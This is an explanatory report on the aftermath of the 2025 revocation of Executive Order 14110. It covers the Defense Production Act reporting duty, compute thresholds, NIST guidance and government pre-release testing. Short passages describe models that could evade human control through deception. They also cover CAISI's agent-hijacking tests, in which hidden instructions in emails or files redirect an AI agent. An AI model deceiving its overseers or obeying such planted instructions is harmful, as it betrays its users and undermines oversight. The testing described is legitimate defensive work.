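# What survived the revocation of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

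## What the order did and how it was revoked

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out how the federal government should promote artificial intelligence (AI) and guard against its risks. It gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, from collecting information about the largest AI models to hiring AI specialists. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Compulsory reporting by AI companies stopped, but most of the documents agencies had finished stayed in place. The rules and programs that lasted usually had independent authority, meaning that a statute or another executive order let the agency act without Biden's order.

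An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. Section 2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, and the order's tasks fall roughly into the same groups: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Most of the order addressed agencies, but a few provisions reached private companies through them. The main one was the duty to report on "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Counts of the tasks vary with the method. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted nearly 150 actions for 50 federal entities,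 and the law firm Akin Gump noted deadlines of 30 to 365 days in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*.

On the order's first anniversary, the Biden administration announced in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed on schedule every action due that year, "more than one hundred in all". The deliverables (the rules, guidance, reports and programs that agencies produced or started because the order required them) included tests of new models before release, guidance on tenant screening, a pilot program giving researchers access to computing power, and the hiring of more than 250 AI practitioners.

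Outsiders could confirm only part of this. For *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) split the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They could verify 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House called complete after 90 days, and 49 of 69 after 180 days. Stanford HAI last updated the tracker's status entries on June 18, 2024, so they can't be used to check the anniversary claim. The gap may also reflect poor public records more than missing work. Even so, agencies had clearly done much of what Biden asked by January 2025, and revoking an instruction does little to undo work already done.

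### Which order revoked it

Trump revoked the 2023 order in section 2 of Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) among 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In section 1, he cited diversity programs, border policy and climate policy as reasons for revoking the whole list, but not AI.

Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress in a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025. The letter, which appears in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), states that the 2023 order "was revoked by Executive Order 14148 of January 20, 2025". Trump wrote under the statutes on national emergencies because Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order that declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity. He told the Speaker that this emergency "remains in effect". The editorial note in the US Code, which CustomsMobile reproduces, cites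 the same subsection of Executive Order 14148.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, did not revoke Executive Order 14110, although many accounts credit it with doing so, partly because of its wording. Section 1 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states, "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", which it describes as barriers to innovation. But no later section revokes anything, and Section 5 deals with actions taken under "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which makes sense only if that order had already been revoked.

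On the day Trump signed the January 23 order, a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), wrongly stated that the order "Revokes the Biden AI Executive Order". The mistake was still appearing in June 2026, when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policy in more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, added an entry titled *Executive Order 14179* (2026) to its online database. The entry dates the order to January 20 and credits it with immediately revoking the 2023 order "and all actions taken under it". AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* also names the wrong order. Crouse (2025), in *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives*, dates the revocation to July 2025 and attributes it to Trump's AI Action Plan, but the plan itself, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*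 (2025), places the rescission "on day one".

Other sources correctly treated the January 23 order as separate from the revocation. FedScoop reported that it called for a review of work done under a "now-revoked" order, and *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the rescission to Executive Order 14148.

Trump revoked Biden's instructions on January 20, and on January 23 he told officials to review what agencies had done under them. Confusing the two dates matters mainly because it can lead to the mistake in the OECD entry, which treats a single order as having ended both the instructions and everything agencies had done to carry them out.

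### What a revocation undoes

Trump's power to revoke the order is undisputed. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains in *Executive Orders* that a President can generally revoke or modify any earlier executive order. It is harder to say what happens to the work done under the order.

When the President orders an agency to do something, the agency does it using the powers it has. The result has its own legal status, which depends on what kind of thing it is and which power the agency used. Revoking the order cancels the President's instruction, so deadlines lapse, agencies no longer have to finish outstanding tasks, and an agency that was acting only because of the order has lost its reason to continue. Finished work remains in place until someone changes or withdraws it.

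How easily someone can do that varies. A published report has no legal force, so it remains published. An agency can legally withdraw its own guidance at will. In a 2016 note quoted in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, the Congressional Research Service wrote that a new President can "immediately direct" agencies to withdraw discretionary guidance.

Final rules are much harder to remove. An agency generally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and publish a reasoned decision, a process the same 2016 note calls "time consuming". Many final rules also rest on a statute. The Biden White House's list of first-year achievements included a regulation requiring health care providers to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI tools. The health department had issued it under the Affordable Care Act, and revoking an executive order changes neither that act nor the rule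 under it. A proposed rule has no such protection. It is a draft for comment that binds nobody, and an agency can leave it unfinished indefinitely.

Trump's two orders did not change the powers that Congress has given to agencies or to the President. Section 4 of Executive Order 14148 and section 6 of Executive Order 14179 contain the same clause, under which nothing in the order affects "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". So the revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act for AI, but it did not change the Act itself, a 1950 law that Biden had used to demand reports from AI companies.

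Law firms took much the same view at the time, with some hesitation. Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway told clients in *Broad Biden Order Is Withdrawn* that Executive Order 14179 "does not automatically repeal everything" that was in place. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth were less sure. In National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, they wrote that it was unclear whether the revocation affected final rules based even partly on the 2023 order, such as one on the export of AI technology and one on health software. Under ordinary rulemaking law, neither rule would fall until the responsible department acted, and the lawyers could not know in January 2025 whether the departments would do so.

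### The reviews and the freeze

Trump set up two reviews of the deliverables, three days apart and under different officials. Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14148 set up the first. It told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all federal actions under any of the 78 revoked documents, and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". Section 3(c) gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Biden's memoranda included one on AI, issued in October 2024, that the 2023 order had called for.

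Section 5(a) of Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI, required the President's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor to review actions taken under the 2023 order. They had to identify any that were or might be inconsistent with, or obstacles to, a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that would take time, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. Section 5(b) gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, the only two documents the order singled out.

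Under this design, an action stayed in place unless officials identified it as an obstacle and the agency then acted on it through whatever procedure the law required. Kumayama and colleagues pointed out that many of Biden's aims, such as competition and American leadership in AI, seemed consistent with Trump's stated policy.

Neither order required the reviewers to publish what they had examined or objected to, and no such list appears to have been published. Reviewers may have approved a guidance document that is still on an agency's website, or they may never have looked at it. In July 2025, six months after the reviews began, the White House recommended another search in its Action Plan, in which OMB would work with all agencies to find rules, memoranda and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".

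A third measure of January 20 applied to regulations in general, not just those on AI. New Presidents usually halt their predecessor's pending regulations, and Covington's *Regulatory Freeze Memorandum* (2025) lists similar freezes in 2009, 2017 and 2021. Trump's version, the Federal Register's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), stopped agencies from issuing new rules until his appointees had reviewed them. Agencies were also to "consider postponing for 60 days" the effective date of rules already published but not yet in effect, a phrase that Vaeth (2025), as acting director of OMB, quoted to agency heads in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze*. According to PolicyRisk, the memorandum defined "rule" broadly enough to include guidance documents and proposed rules. The freeze therefore covered any rules or guidance still pending under the 2023 order, but not rules already in effect.

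### In force, replaced, dormant or ended

As of late 2026, the deliverables fall into four groups. Some still operate, such as the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. The pilot began under the 2023 order, and in July 2025 the Trump administration planned to build a permanent operation on it. Other deliverables have been replaced by something with a similar function. The clearest example is OMB's two memoranda, each of which OMB replaced with a new one in April 2025, according to GAO.

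A dormant deliverable is one that nobody withdrew but that has no effect. An example is the Commerce Department's proposed rule on regular reporting by AI developers, which it published in September 2024 and never made final. The last group is deliverables that stopped or were withdrawn. The main example is the reporting that companies were already doing. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that the requirement to submit safety test results to the government ended on January 20, 2025.

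### Early forecasts

In late January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the most detailed early forecast of what would survive. In ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, David Robusto divided the order's products into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations. He expected that only the standalone projects, finished items such as a technical profile on generative AI and the Energy Department's new permitting tools, would "likely survive". He thought the other three were more vulnerable, partly because career staff respond to a repeal by declining new work and winding down whatever the new administration dislikes, and return to normal only when somebody reaffirms the program. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also told IAPP that finished work would probably stay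 unless agencies replaced it. Mondaq's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* warned contractors that the full effect would emerge only as agencies changed their own rules and guidance, which had sometimes taken months or years in the past.

ARI was right to doubt that the regulations would survive. The categories in between fared better than ARI's scheme implied. Robusto expected the research pilot to avoid immediate closure but thought it might take no new projects. Within six months, the White House wanted to connect more researchers to it. He also thought OMB's guidance was unlikely to last. OMB did replace it, but agencies must still have a chief AI officer.

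The legal basis of the order's products was a better guide to what would survive than their form, which Robusto used to sort them. His own passage on the government's AI Safety Institute shows why. Many people thought the 2023 order had created the institute, but Robusto noted that the Commerce Department had set it up under its own older powers, so it outlived the repeal. He predicted that it would at least be renamed, and it was in June 2025. GAO's figures give an idea of how much federal AI policy had a legal basis outside the order. As of July 2025, its auditors counted 94 current government-wide requirements, drawn from five statutes, three OMB memoranda and six executive orders, two of them from Trump's first term.

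## The reporting requirement for the largest AI models

The revocation ended the 2023 order's reporting requirement but not the Defense Production Act (DPA), the law behind the requirement, so the government might be able to restore it without a new executive order.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. A company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, or showed that it intended to, had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how it protected them, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and what it had done in response. Anyone who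 acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were building a model.

Responsibility for the reporting requirement went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports and surveys American industries for the military. BIS repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to be capable of tasks that posed serious risks, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception, or be easy to modify for such tasks. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching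 those abilities.

A company can't know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it. Section 4.2(b) therefore set thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Secretary issued better ones. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

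### How large the thresholds were

A standard rule of thumb puts training computation at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) reaches the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

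6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

A cluster that just met the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs are well below full speed, and at 40% of the theoretical maximum the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster of this size needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training.

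The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster could reach it in under 17 minutes. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 1.67 trillion tokens. BIS left biological models out of its 2024 proposal and planned to cover them in a separate survey.

### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS collected information under section 4.2 once and later proposed collecting it regularly. Accounts of the order often conflate the one-time collection with the proposal.

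On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS did not write a new regulation first. The public has not seen the answers, because section 705(d) of the DPA forbids the government from disclosing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. The revocation did not require the government to return or destroy what companies had already sent.

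The rule proposed on September 11, 2024 would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports, due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. A company would have had to email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either in the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in section 4.2(a). The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify a reply.

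After reporting such activity, a company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop filing. The rule covered American companies and their foreign branches, as well as individuals and universities.

Because computing power alone triggered the first notice, a developer would not have had to decide whether its own model was dangerous. The order's definition of a cluster covered machines in a single data center with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS also proposed raising that speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the single-site requirement, which could have brought in clusters spread over several buildings.

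Few companies would have had to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time.

Industry groups objected anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Computing power is at best a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. But a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

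Comments closed on October 11, 2024, a little over three months before Trump took office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. BIS does not appear to have published a final rule or a notice of withdrawal since then under the proposal's docket number (BIS-2024-0047) or regulatory identifier (RIN 0694-AJ55).

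### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

Critics argued that Biden had used the wrong statute. Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War so that industry could supply the military. Its best-known powers let a President put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders and finance the production of critical goods. The critics said that demanding safety test results for a commercial product is regulation, and that a President who wants to regulate AI should ask Congress for a law.

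Critics make similar complaints about the Act's use outside AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Grabow is concerned with subsidies to favored industries, which cost taxpayers money in a way that a reporting duty does not, but the charge that Presidents keep stretching the meaning of "national defense" applies to both.

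BIS answered in its proposal that it was studying the industrial base, which section 705 expressly allows. That section lets the President require reports from "any person" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and it covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS also had to connect AI models to defense production, so it pointed out that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve how their equipment maneuvers, and that makers of signals intelligence devices used it to filter out noise. It argued that if foreign militaries were building the largest models into their weapons, American suppliers would need to do the same, and the government had to know who was making such models and whether it should encourage more of them.

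BIS justified the safety questions with the same argument. It said an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in a weapon, and a poorly secured one could fail under enemy attack. BIS also wanted red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries who misused the models.

The wording of section 705 favors the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), particularly on how many companies were training large models and with what hardware, which are ordinary questions for an industrial survey. The link to defense is weaker for the red-team results, because almost any dangerous commercial product could matter to defense if an enemy might misuse it. BIS did not help its case when it announced the rule by describing the information as vital to making AI safe and reliable, resistant to cyberattack and hard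 for adversaries to misuse. That sounds much like the safety regulation its critics had complained about. However, the rule only required companies to report, so BIS could not have used it to block a training run or make a company change its model. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the revocation made it moot.

### Could the duty return without a new order?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still legally impose the reporting requirement, as long as section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) remains in force. BIS based its proposal on the DPA, Executive Order 13603 and the 2023 order, and only the 2023 order has been revoked. President Obama's 2012 Executive Order 13603 delegated DPA powers to the heads of agencies, including the Secretary of Commerce, who passed the survey power on to BIS. Trump has not revoked that order. He amended its energy provisions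 in September 2026, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

BIS also still has the means to send AI developers another mandatory survey like the one it sent in January 2024. It had planned to collect the AI reports under the White House budget office's existing approval for its general industrial surveys. It still studies the defense industry, and in November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to 3D printing, as Newsroom America reported.

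Quarterly reporting would take longer. BIS would have to finish the rule without the order that supplied its thresholds and much of its purpose. It would probably need to propose the rule again so the public could comment on the new reasoning.

A more immediate problem is that section 705 keeps coming close to expiry. Congress wrote an end date into the DPA, and section 705 is not among the four sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt. The Act expired as scheduled on September 30, 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts the gap from October to November as one of at least two lapses in the past 40 years.

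Congress revived the Defense Production Act that November, but only until January 30, 2026. In December, the annual defense act extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap spending act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then extended it to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the stopgap act on September 2, a date inferred from GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

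In early December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) authority for the reporting requirement is still in force, but it will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend the DPA to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that the Senate had no companion bill.

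Policy is a bigger obstacle to a reporting requirement than law. BIS has the means to demand reports but no instruction from the President to do so. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary access, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as "stopping short of formal licensing".

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

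A developer abroad can rent American computing power instead of buying chips. The Commerce Department addressed this in a separate rule proposed in January 2024, which drew on executive orders from two Presidents.

The rule would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, a requirement from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It would also have made providers tell the government when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. That requirement came from section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order, and section 4.2(d) dealt with foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, tied both subsections to the national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump kept in force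 in March 2025.

The revocation therefore removed the basis for only part of the proposal. Commerce could still finalize the identity checks under Trump's 2021 order, but it would need new direction from the President to require the reports on foreign training runs. Commerce had finalized neither part when Trump returned to office and appears not to have done so since, so this proposal is dormant too.

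### Where the 10^26 figure is still used

BIS used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in the AI Diffusion Rule, an export-control rule it issued on January 15, 2025, shortly before the revocation. The rule changed the licensing requirements for exporting advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights. The weight controls applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Revoking the 2023 order did not affect the rule because BIS had issued it under export-control law.

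On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that the plan to rescind was too preliminary to review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule because it suspended legal requirements for every company they covered. Agencies must send such rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect, and Commerce had not done so.

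The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could in theory pursue sales made while this one wasn't enforcing the rule. Independent legal authority kept the rule in effect, but GAO can't force BIS to enforce it, and for now it has little practical effect.

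The states have made more use of the figure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

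New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Starting on January 1, 2027, the agreed version will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

These laws replace only part of what section 4.2 required. Neither law requires a company to give six months' notice of a training run or to disclose where its computing clusters are. But they make more information public than BIS would have, since its survey answers were confidential.

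More models exceed the threshold now than when Biden chose it. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch later estimated that xAI had passed it with Grok 3, released in February 2025. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so any current count of models above 10^26 depends on outside estimates. The 2023 order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the threshold up to date. California's Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the state's definition every year, beginning by January 1, 2027.

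## NIST guidance and government testing of new models

The revocation had little effect on the technical guidance the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for the 2023 order. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, had finished four of its six main documents when the order was revoked on January 20, 2025. It finished a fifth about six weeks later and left the sixth as a draft. The government also kept testing companies' new models before release. That testing was voluntary under Biden and officially still is, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

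### The six documents

| Document | Purpose | Published | Final by January 20, 2025? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Lists the risks of generative AI and actions to manage them | July 26, 2024 | Yes | In force; NIST still listed it beside its main AI risk framework in June 2026 |
| Secure development practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A) | Adds AI-specific steps to NIST's general advice on writing secure software | July 26, 2024 | Yes | In force; no known withdrawal |
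| Plan for global standards work (AI 100-5) | Sets out how the US should help write international AI standards | July 26, 2024 | Yes | In force; no known withdrawal |
| Report on synthetic content (AI 100-4) | Reviews ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated content | November 2024 | Yes | In force; no known withdrawal |
| Draft on misuse of dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1) | Advises developers on measuring and reducing the risk that people misuse their models | Drafts in July 2024 and on January 15, 2025 | No | Dormant; no known final version |
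| Differential privacy guidelines (SP 800-226) | Helps agencies judge claims about a method of protecting personal data | Draft in December 2023, final in March 2025 | No | In force; no known withdrawal |

Nobody has to follow any of these documents, so "in force" means only that the guidance still stands.

The Generative AI Profile is the most general of them. It applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI, to systems that produce text, images and other content. It names 12 risks, from false statements to help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. On the same day, NIST released Dioptra, free software that addressed another of the order's tasks. Users can run attacks on a model with it and measure how much the model's performance drops.

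The differential privacy guidelines deal with a mathematical promise. An agency that publishes statistics can add random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection. A vendor could truthfully call a product with either value differentially private, so a buyer needs to know what to ask.

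AI 800-1 dealt most directly with the dangers that led Biden to regulate large models. NIST's AI Safety Institute published the second draft five days before the revocation, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. According to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new draft added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. It also put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. NIST updated the announcement on February 4, two weeks after the revocation, and was still inviting comments until March 15. It doesn't appear to have published anything further as AI 800-1. In March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) covered AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, on testing and monitoring AI systems, but not 800-1.

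### Why the guidance outlasted the order

Voluntary guidance gives a new administration little to repeal, and companies can go on using it unless an agency bothers to withdraw it.

Congress had also directed NIST to work on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to develop a framework for reducing the risks of AI, support technical standards, and help develop guidelines for trustworthy systems. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 repeats much of that and adds research on cybersecurity. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists both laws and marks the 2023 order "Rescinded 1/20/2025". The page also lists an order Trump signed in February 2019 that directed NIST to plan the government's role in writing AI standards, so AI 100-5 continued work that began in his first term.

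These laws allowed NIST to finish both of its outstanding drafts, but it finished only the one on differential privacy. NIST does not appear to have explained why, though the subject matter probably made the difference. Differential privacy had few political opponents, while AI 800-1 came from an institute with "safety" in its name, and the new administration soon gave that institute a different mission.

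In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a new draft that covers some of the same subject matter as the earlier one. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since September. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without one. A developer would need the same comparison to estimate marginal risk.

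### The unfinished revision of the risk framework

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023, before Biden's order. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration nevertheless told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

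More than 16 months later, NIST has not published the revision. It listed a revised framework among its future work in March 2026, and in August a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still described the new version as in progress. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the old version. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* records that in April 2026 the agency published a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

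The instruction covers only the AI Risk Management Framework, but it could easily affect AI 600-1, the framework's profile for generative AI. The profile's 12 risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and threats to the integrity of information, which overlap with the subjects the White House wants removed. A statute kept the framework in existence but does not protect its wording, because Congress left the content to NIST.

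### From AISI to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The institute continued after the order was revoked because the department had created it under its own powers, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new mission was to serve as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. By March 2026, its stated priorities were wider use of American AI at home and abroad, secure deployment, protection from adversaries, and tracking competition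 with China.

Much of the testing continued after AISI was renamed CAISI. CAISI still assesses whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also leads a task force on these risks that AISI set up in November 2024, whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. CAISI has added tests of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, including for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, as the Action Plan recommended.

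CAISI also continued AISI's work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file so that an AI agent reading it follows them. The testers built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They later added a program that generates attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them to find stronger ones. A fixed list of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so the program measures how much effort an attacker needs to hijack each model.

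The center has since changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left the legal definitions unchanged. By October the center was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Agreements to test models before release

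In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The 2023 order did not require either company to sign, so the revocation did not cancel the agreements.

According to NIST's March 2026 presentation, such agreements with leading developers give CAISI privileged access to models, and CAISI shares its results with each developer in confidence. The developers also waive their terms of service, which would normally forbid testers from trying to break a model's safeguards.

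On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also submit new models for security tests before release. It then removed the announcement without explanation. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, which relied on reporting by Reuters, the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's website, which did not give the details of the deal. The deletion left the public with less information about what the companies had promised, but it isn't good evidence that the agreements ended. In June, The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* still described the three companies as taking part in CAISI's testing.

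These agreements don't replace the reporting requirement in section 4.2 of the 2023 order. Section 4.2 required companies to report on their models and training plans, but not to hand over the models. The agreements let government scientists examine the models directly, which is a better way to check a company's claims about them. However, a company can decline to sign, and the government may learn nothing about a model until it is nearly finished.

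### The June 2026 order

Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Under section 3, the government had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, it also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models.

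The access lasts for up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these organizations, which get the model early partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. A public release could come well after the 30 days, though many accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order gives CAISI a smaller role than one might expect from its testing agreements. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and NIST is only consulted, through the Secretary of Commerce.

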